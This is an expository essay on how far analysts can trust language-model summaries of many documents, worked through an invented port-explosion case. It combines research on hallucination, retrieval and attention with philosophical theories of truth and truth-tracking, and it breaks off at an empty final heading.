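# Truth and trusted sources when language models are used for analysis

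## What a language model does when it reads for an analyst

Developers build a language model by training a program on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then training it further to answer questions. Someone who gives the model a stack of reports and a question gets a fluent summary within minutes. This appeals to analysts because they can no longer read everything relevant to their questions. Whether they should accept the summary depends on the whole system, meaning the model and the documents, search tools, checkers and people that can affect its output. A claim is a single statement in that output that someone can assess as true or false, and false claims can enter at several points.

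### Speed, breadth and doubtful reports

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies on open-source intelligence (intelligence work on publicly available information) and related fields. According to the review, analysts can now access the relevant information, but it is spread across millions of web pages, social media platforms and messaging channels, in many languages, and they lack the capacity to process and verify it in time. Robert Dover, a professor at the University of Hull, describes the same change in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He writes that people in his field used to ask how to draw meaning from scarce data, which meant paying attention to where each item came from, and that they now have to cope with abundant data.

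In December 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* republished two pieces from 2020 alongside a new article on AI in analysis. Borene (2020), in *This Piece Was Written by a Machine*, had written about automating synthesis, and Galascione (2023), in *An Inevitable Future?*, told the profession to prepare for the end of human intelligence analysis. The new article, *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis* by Dennis Gleeson, was more doubtful. Gleeson, a former director of strategy for analytic systems at the CIA, accepted that there was more information than people could handle, but objected that users could not see how a chatbot weighs information, or even which information it used. Analysts care as much about the sourcing of an assertion and the confidence behind it as about the answer itself.

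In 2024 the journal published a stronger version of the objection, which is that chatbots do best where reliable sources are plentiful, and the questions worth an analyst's time rarely have many. The relevant reports are incomplete, contradict one another, and sometimes come from an adversary trying to mislead the analyst. Reading more of these reports faster does not by itself make them more reliable.

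Those articles describe the chatbots of their time. Many current systems fetch documents and attach citations, so a reader can see some of the material the model was given, but not how much each source influenced the answer. Evidence on the reliability of these systems is still limited. Invented content is a concern in more than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, yet only one measured its rate from end to end in a system for open-source intelligence. That study reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce.

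Most of the writers who see value in the tools therefore want to keep a person in charge. Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld, in *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, recommend a "co-pilot" that frees busy analysts for work that needs their expertise. Dover doesn't expect the tools to save labour in the short to medium term, because the analyst's job shifts towards finding the machine's errors. Analysts can find those errors more easily if they know what causes them.

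### The port explosion

In an invented case, an analyst has 400 documents about an explosion at a port. A ministry stated that 12 people died, and ten news outlets reprinted the statement. A hospital registry and a fire-service log, compiled separately, each list 19 deaths. Social media users allege sabotage. The analyst asks a system how many people died and what caused the explosion.

### From training text to summary

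**Training.** The first stage, pretraining, ends long before the explosion. It adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model gives high probability to text like its training text. Some of that text is false, and the model can reproduce the falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call this "garbage in, garbage out", but their main result is that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

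Their argument compares writing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that writes can also sort, if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_sort is the share of statements it misclassifies in a test that is half valid statements and half errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that look plausible. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small.

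Birthdays illustrate the inequality. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, other people's birthdays don't help predict it, and the sorting error is large. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to the model at the end of pretraining, and a model that answered "I don't know" often enough would have an error rate below it. In the port case, the name of one warehouse's safety inspector is the same kind of arbitrary fact.

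A false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) traced hallucinations to large collections of training text. When models gave the wrong universities for US senators, the training text often contained the right ones. When models recommended software packages that did not exist, the names of those packages often appeared in the text already. In other cases, the text contained neither the right fact nor the wrong one. The study's models and error rates are now out of date, but the distinction between these causes still holds.

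The senators case is puzzling because the model had already been exposed to the right answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to that fact, then either let it continue or asked it the question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed. For example, a model may complete "Oasis played their first gig at ..." but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models write out their reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not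 recall directly. Recall was worst for rarely visited topics and reversed questions.

Wikipedia is probably among the best-covered text in any training set, so these figures are likely to overstate how well the models do on more obscure matters. In the port example, a model cannot recall the death toll of an explosion that happened after its training. It can recall background, such as an earlier accident on the same quay, but models recall such rare facts poorly.

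**Retrieval.** To answer a question about anything recent, the system has to fetch documents when the analyst asks it. Commonly, software cuts the documents into passages, scores each passage for similarity to the question and gives the model only the highest-scoring ones. The question "how many people died?" closely matches the ministry's sentence, which occurs eleven times in the collection, but a fire-service log written in times and codes may match it poorly. If the search returns only the ministry's statement and its reprints, everything the model received supports "12 people died", and even careful work in the later stages will not reveal that other evidence is missing.

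Work on long professional documents suggests that the problem is common. *XL-DocBench* (2026) tests systems with 1,519 questions on annual reports, regulations, clinical guidelines and similar files. The documents have a median length of 211 pages and a maximum of 2,303, and nearly three quarters of the questions need evidence from more than one page. Experts marked the pages that hold the evidence, so researchers can tell whether a system missed a page or found it and misused it. Current systems make many errors on the test. Repeated searching does not reliably prevent errors. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four leading models gave up, or returned hesitant wrong answers, long before they ran out of room for more text.

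**Reading.** The analyst could skip the search and give the model all 400 documents at once. What happens then depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each piece of its input contributes to the next word. The share that goes to the relevant passage is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where s* is the score of the relevant passage and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Irrelevant text has low scores and adds little to the denominator. Text that closely resembles the relevant passage adds a lot.

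Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five small models by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts. Neutral padding did almost no harm, on one model up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but sentences that gave the river a different code did a lot. In texts of about 2,000 tokens, one rival code cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter of what it was with no surrounding text, and six or more cut it to about a thirtieth (both figures are geometric averages). Part of this loss is unavoidable, since nothing in the texts marks one code as correct and a human reader would also have to guess. The port file presents the same problem if one looks only at the sentences, with eleven texts giving 12 and two giving 19, but a reader who checks where each number came from has a basis for choosing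 between them.

But length can sometimes hurt accuracy. Liu's task requires only copying a value, and he leaves open the possibility that length hurts reasoning. *General Decision Models* (2026) includes tests of two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on harder questions, and their accuracy fell as the input grew. The models made least use of evidence near the middle of the text, so where the hospital registry sits in the pile could matter.

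What a model learned in training can also interfere with its reading. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models asked to judge whether one statement follows from another may go by whether the second statement appeared in their training text and neglect the first. If most port explosions in the training text have the same cause, the summary may lean towards that cause whatever the 400 documents contain.

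**Writing.** *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that summaries that paraphrase are more prone to false content than those that copy sentences, because rewording can change what a sentence claims. A model summarising several sources can also combine them wrongly. *From Single to Multi* (2024), an early study of five models that summarised up to ten news articles or dialogues, describes models failing to link information that the documents shared and including points that the documents did not have in common.

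*WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test on whole novels and incident reports, gives a clear example. One question asks the model to compare two episodes, far apart in a novel, in which an innocent character looks guilty. In the first, an aunt has burned the letters that would have cleared him. In the second, a wife cannot prove her marriage until her husband returns with the certificate. Qwen3.7-Plus blended the two into one general misunderstanding and scored 36.7 out of 100, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept them apart and scored 96.7. The best of the 18 systems scored 75.3% on the whole test. In the port case, a model that merged the sources might write "between 12 and 19 people died". No document gives that range, so the sentence, though it sounds careful, presents a disagreement between sources as an uncertainty that none of them expressed.

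**Guessing.** The evidence may run out at any of these stages, and the model can then abstain by declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have in effect trained models not to abstain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining always scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score in this way. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds no clear answer. If none of the 400 documents establishes a cause, a model trained this way may still name the one given in the posts, sabotage.

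### Truth, grounds and trust

Suppose the system answers "19 people died". Whether the claim is true depends on what happened at the port, though what "true" means is less simple for a claim about cause or blame. The system's grounds for the claim depend on where it got the number. If it drew on the hospital registry and the fire-service log, it had good grounds. If it missed both and took the number from another explosion in its training text, it had none, even if 19 is correct. A claim made on good grounds can also be false, since two separate records may both be wrong.

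Researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, so a guess of 19 that happened to be correct would not count. Ravichander and colleagues would count it, because they include any statement in a summary that the supplied text does not support, even a correct one. An analyst who reads that a system has a low hallucination rate needs to know which definition the testers used.

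The reader sees only part of what the system did, so a bare "19 people died" looks the same whether it came from the registry or from a guess. Without sources or any knowledge of how often the system has been right on similar questions, the reader has little reason to trust the claim, even if the system had excellent grounds for it. Gleeson made this complaint in 2023. The reader has more reason to trust the claim if the answer names the registry and the log, mentions that the ministry gives 12, and lets the reader open all three.

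## Deciding what "true" means for each kind of claim

An analyst checking a claim about the port has to know what would make it true, and that differs from claim to claim. "The ministry says 12 people died" is true if the ministry said that, even if 19 people died. Some philosophers argue that nothing a language model writes is true or false.

The usual starting point is a schema from the logician Alfred Tarski:

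$$\text{“}p\text{” is true if and only if } p$$

If we replace p with a sentence about the port, this becomes: "19 people died" is true if and only if 19 people died. The left side mentions the sentence, and the right side uses it to describe the port. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), a survey article revised in 2025, Tarski meant this as a condition that any adequate theory of truth must meet, and theories that disagree about what truth is can all meet it. He also showed how the truth of a long sentence depends on the truth of its parts. Analysts rely on the same idea when they break a sentence into parts to check it. "Saboteurs caused the explosion and 19 people died" is false if there were no saboteurs, no matter how good the evidence for the death count is.

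### Four theories of truth

To compare the theories, suppose that exactly 19 people did die.

**Correspondence.** On the correspondence theory, which G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell adopted around 1910, a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. In the standard modern version, a fact is a piece of the world made up of things and their properties, and the parts of a true statement match the parts of a fact and are arranged in a matching way. The ministry's figure is wrong because it is not a fact that exactly 12 people died, and it would still be wrong if every newspaper in the country printed it.

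This is close to what most people mean by "true", but it gives an analyst no procedure. The explosion is over, so nobody can compare the sentence with it directly, and the analyst has only documents that other people wrote. Some claims also have no obvious fact to match. Philosophers still disagree about whether there are negative facts, such as the fact that nobody planted a bomb, and it is even harder to identify the fact that would match "the safety inspections were inadequate".

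**Coherence.** According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, where coherence means more than the absence of contradiction. One argument for it is that only a belief can justify another belief, so justification consists in fitting with one's other beliefs. If a fully justified belief is also true, then truth consists in the same thing.

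Coherence fails as a standard for analysis because sources can share a mistake. In the search that finds only the ministry's statement and its reprints, a summary could report that 12 people died, that the ministry confirmed the figure and that national media carried it. That summary would be fully coherent, so "12 people died" would count as true. If someone then found the fire-service log, which records 19 deaths, the log would be the item that didn't fit with the others.

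A defender of the theory could answer that the system of beliefs should include all 400 documents. The registry and the log would then count against the figure of 12, but coherence alone doesn't settle which figure to give up, and rejecting two documents changes less than rejecting eleven. And if the registry and the log had missed the same seven people as the ministry, the official records would all agree on a false number. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) quotes Russell's 1912 version of this objection, that a novel can be self-consistent without being true. Most philosophers now accept that coherence is necessary for truth but not sufficient. Checking a summary for contradictions is therefore worthwhile, since a summary that contradicts itself must contain a false claim, but passing the check is only weak evidence that the summary is true.

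**Pragmatism.** The American pragmatists tied truth to inquiry. Charles Sanders Peirce held that true beliefs are those that would remain settled at the end of a prolonged investigation. William James held that true beliefs never conflict with later experience. On either view, "12 people died" is false because later events would overturn it, perhaps when the families of the other seven came forward. Both views suit analysts in one respect, since they give a reason to treat an early death toll as provisional.

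But analysts have to report long before the inquiry ends. The evidence needed to answer a question can also be lost. If the fire destroyed every trace of how it began, investigators may never establish whether a worker dropped a cigarette, yet most people would say that he either did or didn't. Some later philosophers identify truth with what people could in principle verify, and they accept that there is then no reason to call such a claim true or false. An analyst who followed them would have to treat a question that can't be settled as having no answer.

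**Deflationism.** Deflationists doubt that truth has a deep nature for a theory to describe. Frank Ramsey held that calling a sentence true means the same as the sentence itself. Later deflationists such as Horwich hold that the instances of Tarski's schema are all there is to say about truth. The word is still useful because it lets people endorse claims without repeating them. For example, "everything in the summary is true" endorses every claim in the summary. On this view, the ministry's figure is an error simply because it is not the case that 12 people died. The theory gives no guidance on evidence and no reason to prefer the registry to a newspaper, though a deflationist would reply that nobody should expect a theory of truth to do that.

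For most work on the port file, an analyst can likewise use the schema and leave the nature of truth to philosophers. If documents agree on a claim, or the claim holds up under further investigation, that is then evidence that it is true, but not what makes it true.

### Accuracy measures agreement with a key

Developers usually report a system's accuracy, the share of its answers that match an answer key. Somebody wrote the key, and some of its answers may be wrong. Let a be the system's accuracy and e the share of questions on which the key is wrong. If every question has exactly one right answer, the share of the system's answers that are in fact right, t, lies within e of the accuracy:

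$$a - e \;\leq\; t \;\leq\; a + e$$

When an answer key is wrong, an answer that matches it is an error, and one that differs from it may be right. Suppose someone writes 100 questions about the port and gets ten of the answers wrong by taking them from the ministry's statement. A system that scores 90% against this key could be right on anything from 80 to 100 of the questions. The mistakes also favour a system that relied on the ministry, which would gain all ten points, over one that found the registry, which would lose them.

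Even tests written by experts can contain many errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, presents a corrected version of the institute's test of very hard mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That figure is not a value for e, because an error in a problem need not make the listed answer wrong. But mathematical questions usually have definite answers, so a key for questions about a recent explosion is likely to be harder to get right. Correcting a key also makes sense only if truth differs from accuracy, because if "right" meant "matches the key", no key could contain a wrong answer.

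Li, Yi and Chen (2025) go further in *Beyond Accuracy*, objecting that regulators in Britain and the EU, and AI companies themselves, treat accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination. They write that accuracy usually means agreement with a "ground truth" dataset, whereas truth is "contested and multi-dimensional". Besides correspondence and coherence, they list consensus theory, which defines truth as what a community would agree on under ideal conditions; constructivism, which holds that social, cultural and historical context shapes truth; and positivism, which grounds truth in empirical verification and logical consistency. They argue that an accurate answer may come close to truth in the positivist's sense but is unlikely to pass the other tests, which also involve justification, context and interpretation.

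They are right that accuracy is not truth, but in the rest of the argument they confuse what makes a claim true with how people find out that it is true. "19 people died" could be true on the night of the explosion, before anyone had justified it or agreed on it. The theories on the list also compete with each other, so a claim can be true under one and false under another. A day later, "12 people died" fits eleven documents, and most of the public may believe it, but it is still false if 19 people died. If each theory supplied one dimension of truth, the claim would be partly true, which doesn't help someone who has to decide how many families to contact.

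Coherence theorists would reject this reply because they use coherence to explain what truth is, not only to test for it. They would then have to accept that the shared mistake about the port is true, or appeal to an ideal set of beliefs that no analyst has.

Context affects what a sentence claims. For example, "died in the explosion" may or may not include someone who died in hospital a month later. Once the analyst has fixed the meaning, context no longer affects whether the claim is true. Li and colleagues also point out that an answer can be accurate and still mislead. A summary might correctly report the ministry's figure but leave out the registry. Every sentence would be true, but the reader would come away with the wrong number. Analysts need to check for such omissions separately, even if they use a wider definition of truth.

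### Truth as agreement between models and people

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose a consensus theory of truth for language models. They argue that a text-only model has no senses and gets facts only through the people who write its training text, rate its answers and talk to it. They conclude that correspondence to the world is the wrong standard for such a model, and that its correctness depends on human feedback.

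That feedback commonly works as follows. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer people preferred, and y_l is the one they liked less. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the function σ turns the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss L falls as the preferred answers score further above the others. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low rating as a community's sanction against an incorrect claim.

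This is a reasonable account of why a model produces a given output, but it doesn't work as an account of truth, because nothing in the formula refers to the port. If the raters have read only the ministry's statement, they will prefer "12 people died", and training will reward that answer.

Arai and Tsugawa write that if someone replaced every "apples are red" in the training text with "apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. They take this to show how easily people can distort the truths that reach a model. But people can distort the truth about apples only if apples have a colour that doesn't depend on the text. Robert Brandom, the philosopher whose theory of meaning they adopt, also distinguishes what people do from what it would be correct to do, and ratings record only what people did. Arai and Tsugawa reply that outsiders can describe as habits what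 members of a community follow as rules. Even so, every rater could follow the rules and be wrong about the death toll. Arai and Tsugawa's proposal also extends to models that rate one another's answers, where the agreement need not involve any person.

### Whether a model's output can be true or false

Every theory so far applies truth to things that have meaning, such as beliefs or sentences that someone understands. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's outputs have no meaning. If they are right, the outputs can't be true or false.

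Their argument has two premises. The first is that words need a speaker's intentions to have a definite meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". The object is actually a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though the sentence has a true reading, because she meant the animal. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words. Any string of letters could mean different things in different possible languages, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another for her words to have a definite meaning.

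The other premise is that language models lack such intentions, including the unreflective kind that ordinary speakers have. A model processes numbers that stand for tokens, and it is trained to predict the next token whatever the tokens stand for. The same type of program can process protein sequences or brain scans. In the port case, "there were 19 casualties" could mean 19 dead, or 19 dead and injured combined. If a hospital clerk wrote the sentence, the clerk's intention would determine which meaning was correct, but on this view nothing would determine it if a model wrote the sentence.

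Critics have attacked both premises. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several replies that question the need for intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a name keeps its reference as it passes through a community. Someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it, says something false about Peano, even if she knows nothing else about him. A model's training text comes from the same community, so the model's use of "Peano" could refer to him too. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that Saul Kripke, who developed this theory of names, required the person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor. Koch responds that a model's design, which makes it reproduce patterns of past use, takes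 the place of that intention. Pepp holds that mechanical repetition is enough.

The premise about models is weaker in its details. Hattangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" receives the same numerical code whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. This is correct for the first step of processing, but as Millière and Buckner explain, the model then adjusts each token's code according to the words around it. They also warn that training a model to predict tokens doesn't mean it does nothing else. Hattangadi and Schoubye can still reply that any set of numbers, however finely adjusted, is open to many interpretations.

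Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions and still produces meaningful pages. Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful, because they preserve what an author wrote, but object that a model composes new sentences. They also argue that meaning doesn't shape a model's output, because training would have produced the same model if people had used the same English sentences with different meanings. But a photocopier would also have produced the same pages, so this argument would count against photocopies too. The difference between copying and composing is a better objection. The dispute depends on theories of meaning that philosophers haven't settled and that testing models on more questions won't settle.

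In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant similarly argues that language models represent a class of "appropriate" texts, which their makers define through the data they filter and the answers they reward. Taking an output as a direct description of the world is therefore a misuse, like using a map of Lisbon in Brussels. The map still represents Lisbon, because rules of proper use determine what a map is for. One of Ruyant's reasons for this view of language models is that tokens often don't match units of meaning. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these fragments don't stand for parts of anything in the world.

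That reason is not convincing, because letters don't stand for parts of things either, and people use them to write about ports. Ruyant's main point is a fair warning about a model that answers from training alone, since an answer its makers count as appropriate may not be true. But he allows that the sentences a model represents may be meaningful in themselves. If they are, an example of appropriate text about the port can also be true, and when the system has fetched the registry, the analyst can check the text against it.

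Mácha makes the more limited claim that a model cannot reliably avoid falsehood, even if all its training text is true, unless it has a place to record statements and whether they are true. He argues that truth belongs to propositions, meaning complete statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and that current models store relations among tokens and have no such place. He cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers corrected a model's answer about the capital of Namibia, and the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

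The experiment shows that changing one fact can disturb another. This could be because the model stores facts in overlapping form, so it need not mean that the model stores none. David Chalmers, whom Mácha criticises, thinks a model's middle layers may already hold something like propositions. Researchers can look for such representations inside a model, but Millière and Buckner stress that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. Finding a matching pattern does not show that the pattern meets this condition.

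A sentence can be true even if the machine that produced it contains no proposition, and Mácha accepts that an output may be true by coincidence. A printed tide table has no inner record of what is true, yet sailors can still find its entries right or wrong. His argument challenges the system's reliability, and in particular its truth-tracking (whether its claims would have been different had the facts been different).

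Even Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from language models. They compare an output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell a sentence. A reader interprets the trail as if a competent English speaker had written it, which gives it what they call "ersatz meaning". Asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may mention a bat, and the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question and is likely to teach the reader something. Hattangadi and Schoubye concede that if the chatbot asserts nothing, the reader isn't relying on anyone's testimony, and it is unclear what the knowledge rests on.

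In the port example, the analyst can read "19 people died" in its ordinary sense and check the registry, which shows 19 deaths. The analyst's knowledge then rests on entries that hospital staff wrote and meant. Without a named source, it can rest only on the system's past record, as it does with an instrument. Exact quotations have an advantage because, on Hattangadi and Schoubye's own account of photocopies, a faithful copy keeps its author's meaning. Once analysts put a sentence into a report under their own names, they mean something by it, so it can be true or false even if the model's output was neither. They should decide what they mean before including it, and replace "casualties" with "deaths" if they mean deaths.

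### Six claims about the port

Some philosophers think truth itself varies with the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Lynch's suggestion that claims about material objects are true by corresponding to the world, while moral claims may be true because people have sufficient warrant to assert them. Even analysts who reject this view need to check different kinds of claims in different ways.

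Attributions are the easiest claims to check but also the easiest to misuse. "The ministry says 12 people died" remains true even if the ministry is wrong, so a summary made up entirely of attributions could be accurate without establishing how many people died. An analyst should decide whether to check the attribution or the figure inside it.

A death count depends on which deaths it includes. The ministry's 12 may cover only bodies at the scene, while the registry's 19 may include people who died in hospital, so both could be correct. "12 people have died" may also mean "at least 12 so far", which is true if 19 died. Writing down the definition, with a cut-off date, shows whether the sources disagree.

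Claims about causes involve what would have happened otherwise. Saying that a welding spark caused the explosion usually means that the explosion wouldn't have happened without the spark, and no document can record an event that didn't take place. An event may also have several causes. The spark, the stored chemicals and a broken sprinkler could each have been necessary, so a summary that lists only one as "the cause" leaves out the others.

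Analysts can't check a forecast until its date arrives. If the forecast gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that the port will reopen by June, a single outcome can't show that the number was wrong, so analysts have to score many forecasts together. Evaluations often combine a factual claim with a standard. "The inspections were inadequate" becomes largely checkable if the analyst names the rule that the inspections broke, though people may still disagree about whether the rule was a good one.

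| Claim | What would make it true | What check is possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Event:** "There was an explosion at the port on Tuesday." | An explosion took place there on that day. | Compare records that people made separately, such as the fire-service log and the hospital registry. |
| **Attribution:** "The ministry says 12 people died." | The ministry said so, whether or not 12 people died. | Read the ministry's own statement and look for later corrections. |
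| **Count:** "19 people died in the explosion." | Exactly 19 people fit the stated definition, for example those who died of blast injuries within 30 days. | Fix the definition, then match names and dates of death across the registry and the log. |
| **Cause:** "A welding spark set off the stored chemicals." | The spark ignited them, and without it the explosion would not have happened. | Examine physical evidence and test rival explanations. The question may stay open. |
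| **Forecast:** "The port will reopen by 1 June." | The port reopens on or before that date. | Check the assumptions now and the outcome on 1 June. |
| **Evaluation:** "The safety inspections were inadequate." | The inspections fell short of a stated standard. If there is no stated standard, philosophers disagree about what would make it true. | Compare the inspection records with the standard, and argue for the standard separately. |

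## Deciding what it would take for the system to track the truth

An analyst can't check every claim in a summary of 400 documents and has to trust the system for some of them. One correct answer is little reason to trust it. Bertrand Russell described someone who reads the time from a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. Her belief is true, but if she had looked an hour later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong. For decades, philosophers have proposed tests to distinguish knowledge from this kind of luck, and analysts can apply those tests to a system.

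### Two conditions for tracking

Nozick (1981) proposed that people know something when their true belief "tracks" the fact. Applied to a system and a claim p, his two conditions are:

- If p were false, the system would not say p.
- If p were true, the system would say p.

"Says" means only that the claim appears in the output. Becker and Black explain in *The resilience of sensitivity* that Nozick called the first condition "variation" and the second "adherence". Most philosophers now call the first "sensitivity".

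To apply the first condition, we imagine a situation in which p is false but which is otherwise as close as possible to the actual one, and we keep the system's method the same. Suppose 19 people died and the system reports 19 deaths. In the closest situation where that number is wrong, perhaps one of the victims survived. The hospital clerk would then have listed 18 deaths, and a system that relied on the registry would have reported 18. A system that took the number from a different explosion in its training text would still have reported 19, so it fails in the same way as the stopped clock. The second condition concerns small changes to the situation that leave p true. If the system found the registry only because of one lucky search term, it might easily have missed the 19 deaths.

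The best-known objection to these conditions is that a system can track a claim without tracking what follows from it. If 19 people died, it can't be the case that 12 died and someone forged both records to show 19. But if someone had forged them, a system that relied on the records would still have said they were genuine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Nozick accepted this consequence, and with it the unorthodox view that someone can know one thing, know that a second follows from it, and still not know the second. Wolff (1998), in *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)*, notes that the conditions also allow someone to know "p and q" without knowing q, which many critics consider absurd. For example, the system may track "19 people died and the records are genuine" but not "the records are genuine".

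These results count against the conditions as a definition of knowledge, but analysts can still learn from them that reading the registry doesn't show that it is genuine. Jonathan Vogel, whose objections Becker and Black summarise, makes the related point that some claims, such as the claim that one's own source is accurate, can never pass the first condition because of what they are about.

The first condition also can't be used to test mathematical answers, because 12 and 7 make 19 in every situation. Steven Luper objects to the demand that a method never miss a truth. His objection matters for systems that abstain, because a system that often declines to answer fails the second condition even though the answers it gives may be dependable.

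### Safety

The main rival condition, safety, requires that the person could not easily have held the belief falsely. Testing a system for safety means starting from its output and checking whether the claim is true in the nearby situations where the system makes it. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any close situation, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones.

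The two conditions give different results for the forgery. If forging both records would have taken an unlikely conspiracy, the system could not easily have been wrong to call them genuine, so its claim is safe even though it isn't sensitive. John Greco argues that people want an informant's claims to be safe rather than sensitive, because they care about situations they might be in, not remote ones.

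But somebody has to decide which situations are close. In a country whose officials have forged hospital records before, forgery is a close possibility. Williamson accepts that people can't settle closeness without already judging whether someone knows, so his version of safety can't serve as an independent test of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says safety's chief advantage is that it avoids Nozick's first problem, but Kvanvig, in *Truth-tracking and the value of knowledge*, denies that it avoids the problem.

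### From conditions to rates

Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaces imagined situations with probabilities. For a system, the two that matter are

$$P(\text{says } p \mid p) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{says } p \mid \text{not } p)$$

The system should make the claim often when the claim is true and rarely when it is false. On Roush's view, the limits for these two rates depend on how serious each kind of error is for the person judging. In *Tracking Truth*, a review of Roush's earlier book, Arló-Costa (2006) reports that Roush set both thresholds at 95%, which means a rate above 95% when the claim is true and below 5% when it is false.

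Roush's main argument is that similarity is the wrong guide to which possibilities matter. For example, someone is looking at a tree. In one possible situation, a freak cosmic ray has vaporised the tree and taken on its appearance. In another, landscapers have dug it up and driven it away. The cosmic ray case is physically closer to reality, but nobody thinks it threatens her knowledge, because it is so improbable. Using probabilities instead of similarity makes every way p could be false count in proportion to its likelihood.

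Arló-Costa objects that Roush is addressing a different question, because conditional probabilities follow a different logic from statements about what would have happened. He also objects that she never settles whose probabilities they are. These objections are serious for a theory of knowledge but matter less to an analyst, who can estimate both rates by asking the system about past accidents that investigators have since resolved.

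Suppose such a test gives rates of 95% and 30%. The probability that a claim is true once the system has made it is

$$P(p \mid \text{says } p) = \frac{P(\text{says } p \mid p)\,P(p)}{P(\text{says } p \mid p)\,P(p) + P(\text{says } p \mid \text{not } p)\,P(\text{not } p)}$$

where P(p) is the prior, the probability the analyst gave the claim beforehand. Say the analyst thought it 50% likely that the warehouse held unlicensed chemicals, and the system says it did. The probability rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.15), or 76%. If the analyst gave sabotage a prior of 10% and the system says there was sabotage, the probability rises only to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.27), or 26%. The system has the same two rates in both cases, but its claim about sabotage is still probably false.

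Raising the first rate to 100% would lift the 26% only to 27%, while cutting the second from 30% to 5% would lift it to 68%. For surprising claims, then, avoiding false claims matters far more than finding every true one. Even a system that exactly met Roush's 95% thresholds would be wrong about a third of the time when it made claims with a 10% prior. Safety roughly requires a high value on the left side of the equation, which depends on the prior as well as on the system.

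The calculation can go wrong in two ways. The analyst may have formed the prior by reading the ministry's statement, and if the system relied on the same statement, the calculation counts it twice. The test questions may also be unlike the new question. A system could get its 30% on ordinary industrial accidents and do much worse when social media is full of sabotage rumours. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the generality problem. Any answer belongs to many classes of answers, with different error rates, and the analyst can't tell from the answer itself which class to use.

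### Following the documents and following the world

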